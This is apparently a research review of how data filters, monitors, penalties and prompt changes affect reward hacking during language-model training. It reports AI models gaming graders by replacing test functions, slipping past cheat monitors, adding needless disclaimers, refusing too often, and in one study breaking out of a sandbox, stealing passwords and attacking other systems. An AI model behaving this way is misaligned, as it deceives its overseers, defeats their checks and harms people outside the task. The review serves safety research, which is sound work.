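Azarbal and colleagues think the model learned from the reasoning written before the code. Half of the kept responses mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one case, the model considered adding a condition to work around the wrong tests, then wrote the correct function. With the instruction deleted, such examples teach the model to consider special cases unprompted, and it may then use them. The filter kept a risky habit because the outcome was good, as it did with the hurried drives that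 met no traffic.

The same dataset also made the larger GPT-4o hack more. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but every model hacked more than when the instruction stayed in the prompts. The effect therefore depends on how often the model hacked before training. If a model rarely considers cheating, learning to consider it may outweigh the honest endings. If a model already cheats often, it has more to learn from those endings.

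Training a model on the code alone would test whether the reasoning causes the effect, but Azarbal and colleagues didn't do this. They found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think it explains reward hacking in leading models. They report that the filtered data produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. But the ordinary training kept the instruction to hack, so the model could learn to hack only when told to, which makes the comparison less striking.

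Training a language model on documents that discuss reward hacking, without demonstrating it, can change how often the model cheats. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments in which hacking rose or fell depending on the documents. A filter that removes only demonstrations of cheating would have kept all of these documents.

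### Traits that a content filter misses

The suspicious reasoning in Azarbal and colleagues' data was readable, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They filtered out every response that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining responses, and asked the student for its favourite animal.

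When the teacher model was biased toward wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. The teacher's numbers contained no references to wolves, so the filter couldn't have removed the trait by deleting them. One hypothesis is that the student's weights tie certain numbers to unrelated words, so learning to produce the teacher's numbers also changes how likely the student is to produce those words.

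The effect depended strongly on the training method. The 50.4% result came from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The number of added weights grows with a setting called rank. The effect was strongest at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. Nief and colleagues report that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

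Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the opening instructions given to the model. At rank 32, removing the system prompt before asking about animals reduced the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. But when training and testing both used a system prompt that named ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9% at rank 8. Subliminal learning is therefore unreliable but can be very strong under the right conditions.

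Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. Their evidence is strong for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models trained through OpenAI's own service, whose training method isn't public. And because a preference for wolves is harmless, these results don't show how readily a dangerous tendency would pass through a filter.

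### Dropping cheats or penalizing them

With fixed data, TraC trained the policy away from unsafe trajectories, while BC-Safe discarded them. *Steering RL Training* makes a similar comparison during reinforcement learning on coding problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, could replace the function that tested its code. Without countermeasures, it found this loophole after 80 to 100 training steps and cheated in about 79% of test responses. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the function.

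The researchers used a monitor to flag cheats, then either removed the flagged responses from training (screening) or subtracted as much reward as a correct solution would earn (a penalty). With a perfect monitor, cheating fell to 0.9% under screening and to almost 0 under the penalty. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

Some cheating remained under perfect screening because the monitor flagged only wrong solutions that passed by replacing the test function. Correct solutions that also replaced it stayed in the training data, and this behaviour became more common. As in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, the filter removed the bad outcomes but kept behaviour that led towards them.

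The penalty also worked better than screening when monitors were imperfect. One monitor, a language-model judge, caught 85% to 95% of cheats but was right only about half the time overall. With this judge, the model learned to cheat in two of three screening runs, while the penalty still protected against cheating. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

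A penalty can be too small to discourage cheating if the monitor misses too many cheats. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a cheat earns 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 70% of cheats, cheating earns 0.3 on average. If honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, they earn 0.2 on average, so training favours cheating. A monitor that catches 90% of cheats lowers the average reward for cheating to 0.1, so training favours honest attempts.

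Screening can also give the cheats that the monitor misses more influence on each update, as happened in one run where it removed more than half of the responses. The model may learn to evade the monitor. In runs where cheating took over, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of these runs, the responses grew longer, which made them harder for the judge to classify. There were too few runs to show that evasion caused the fall in accuracy.

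Penalties may also prevent emergent misalignment, in which cheating spreads into other bad behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that broader misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. *Steering RL Training* cites concurrent work at Anthropic (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) in which penalties based on a perfect monitor reduced emergent misalignment in a much larger model. That work is good evidence for penalties when the designer can identify every cheat, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

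### Changing the prompt instead of the data

Azarbal and colleagues' result suggests a remedy that doesn't require finding every cheat. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the change of prompts in their experiment. The model writes responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. It learns to behave well even when the prompt allows it to misbehave. The paper reports that this prevented models from learning to misbehave in four settings, for example by special-casing incorrect tests or replacing test functions.

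A related method, inoculation prompting, uses prompts that request or permit cheating during training and removes them afterwards. The aim is for the model to associate cheating with those prompts and not with coding in general. Anthropic reports one case in which a model didn't learn to hack from demonstrations of hacking paired with prompts that requested the hacks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with such prompts scored almost the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

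The results in *Steering RL Training* were weaker. Inoculation reduced cheating on average, but some models still cheated almost all the time after the researchers removed the prompt. The prompt that gave the best protection also reduced coding performance the most.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem, which also affects incomplete filtering. They trained models on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and code containing security flaws, then asked them open questions unrelated to security. Models trained on a mix with 20% insecure code looked safe in the usual test. But when told to answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%.

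Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 without the coding format. The usual test was therefore almost no guide to how much bad data the models had learned from. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when the format resembled that code. A filter that leaves 5% bad examples in the training data could produce a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

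Later training on good data didn't remove the problem either. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, but coding cues could still trigger misaligned answers. After training with inoculation prompts, statements of the same form could also bring the misbehaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when the models trained on their own responses or on examples with reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually involves both, so these results may overstate the risk there.

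### Too many refusals

A harm filter can also make a model too cautious. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so it easily passes a harm threshold, while a helpful answer to a sensitive question may not.

Suppose a model answers 80% of harmless questions about medicines and refuses the other 20%. If the judge wrongly drops half of the answers and none of the refusals, a third of the kept responses are refusals. If the model learned to copy this mixture and the process were repeated, it would refuse half of the questions after the second round and two-thirds after the third. A reward threshold can remove the refusals, but if the judge has also dropped every helpful answer to a question, the model has no example of how to answer it.

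*Safe RLHF*'s cost model is prone to this error, according to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025). Even when two responses are both harmless, the model's comparison term has to give one of them a higher cost. If both have a cost of −1, the comparison term pushes that response's cost up with a strength of 0.5, while its safe label pushes the cost down with a strength of only 0.27, so the cost rises towards the unsafe side of the boundary.

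*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives two safe responses that the older cost model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70. The paper's own cost model, a language model trained to classify responses by their meaning, scored them at 0.05 and 0.35, classifying both as safe. These two examples show that the older model makes this error, but not how often, and better scores don't establish that the trained model refuses less.

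False alarms also reduced useful learning in *Steering RL Training*. Across its runs, monitor accuracy correlated with coding performance, at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. A penalty on an honest response discourages the good code in it, while screening only discards the response. The choice between screening and penalties therefore depends partly on whether missed cheats or false alarms do more damage.

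More safety data may not help if it comes from situations unlike those where the model needs to be safe. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, researchers trained a small model on a scaled-down version of the company's safety data, which consisted mostly of conversations without tools. Misbehaviour in tests where the model acted as an agent fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Training on more refusals from such conversations could make a model less helpful in chat without making it much safer as an agent.

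### Removing whole environments

An environment consists of tasks, the tools for them and a grader. If the grader has a loophole, a filter has to catch every response that exploits it. Repairing or removing the environment stops training from rewarding those responses. In *Steering RL Training*, the model trained without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time and needed no monitor.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's commercial training after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and had exploited a reward for honesty by adding unnecessary disclaimers. Anthropic went back to an earlier version and changed the training environments before continuing.

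By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for loopholes, broken tasks or incorrect settings, and returned them to training only after repairing them. Some faulty environments still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

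Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks in the summer, after Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems where models run. Nolan (2026) notes that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor. This pause was mainly meant to contain the model during training, while the April freeze concerned the quality of its experience.

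Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments with known loopholes to study the effects of faulty environments. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other organizations' systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized attack. In tests with no clear grader, however, the trained model appeared aligned, so ordinary safety tests could easily have missed the change.

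The before-and-after comparison strongly suggests that training in these environments caused the attacks. It doesn't fully isolate the loopholes as the cause, because the model also received a large amount of extra reinforcement learning. Training another copy on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the two effects. Anthropic's released models didn't attack as much in these simulations, but their training differed in other ways too.

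Faulty environments are also unlikely to explain all the misbehaviour in the real incidents. Anthropic later investigated why Claude had reasoned in a biased way, ignoring evidence that it was acting on the real internet. The company found no single cause, and the behaviour hadn't become more common during reinforcement learning. In a separate test, adding environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning.
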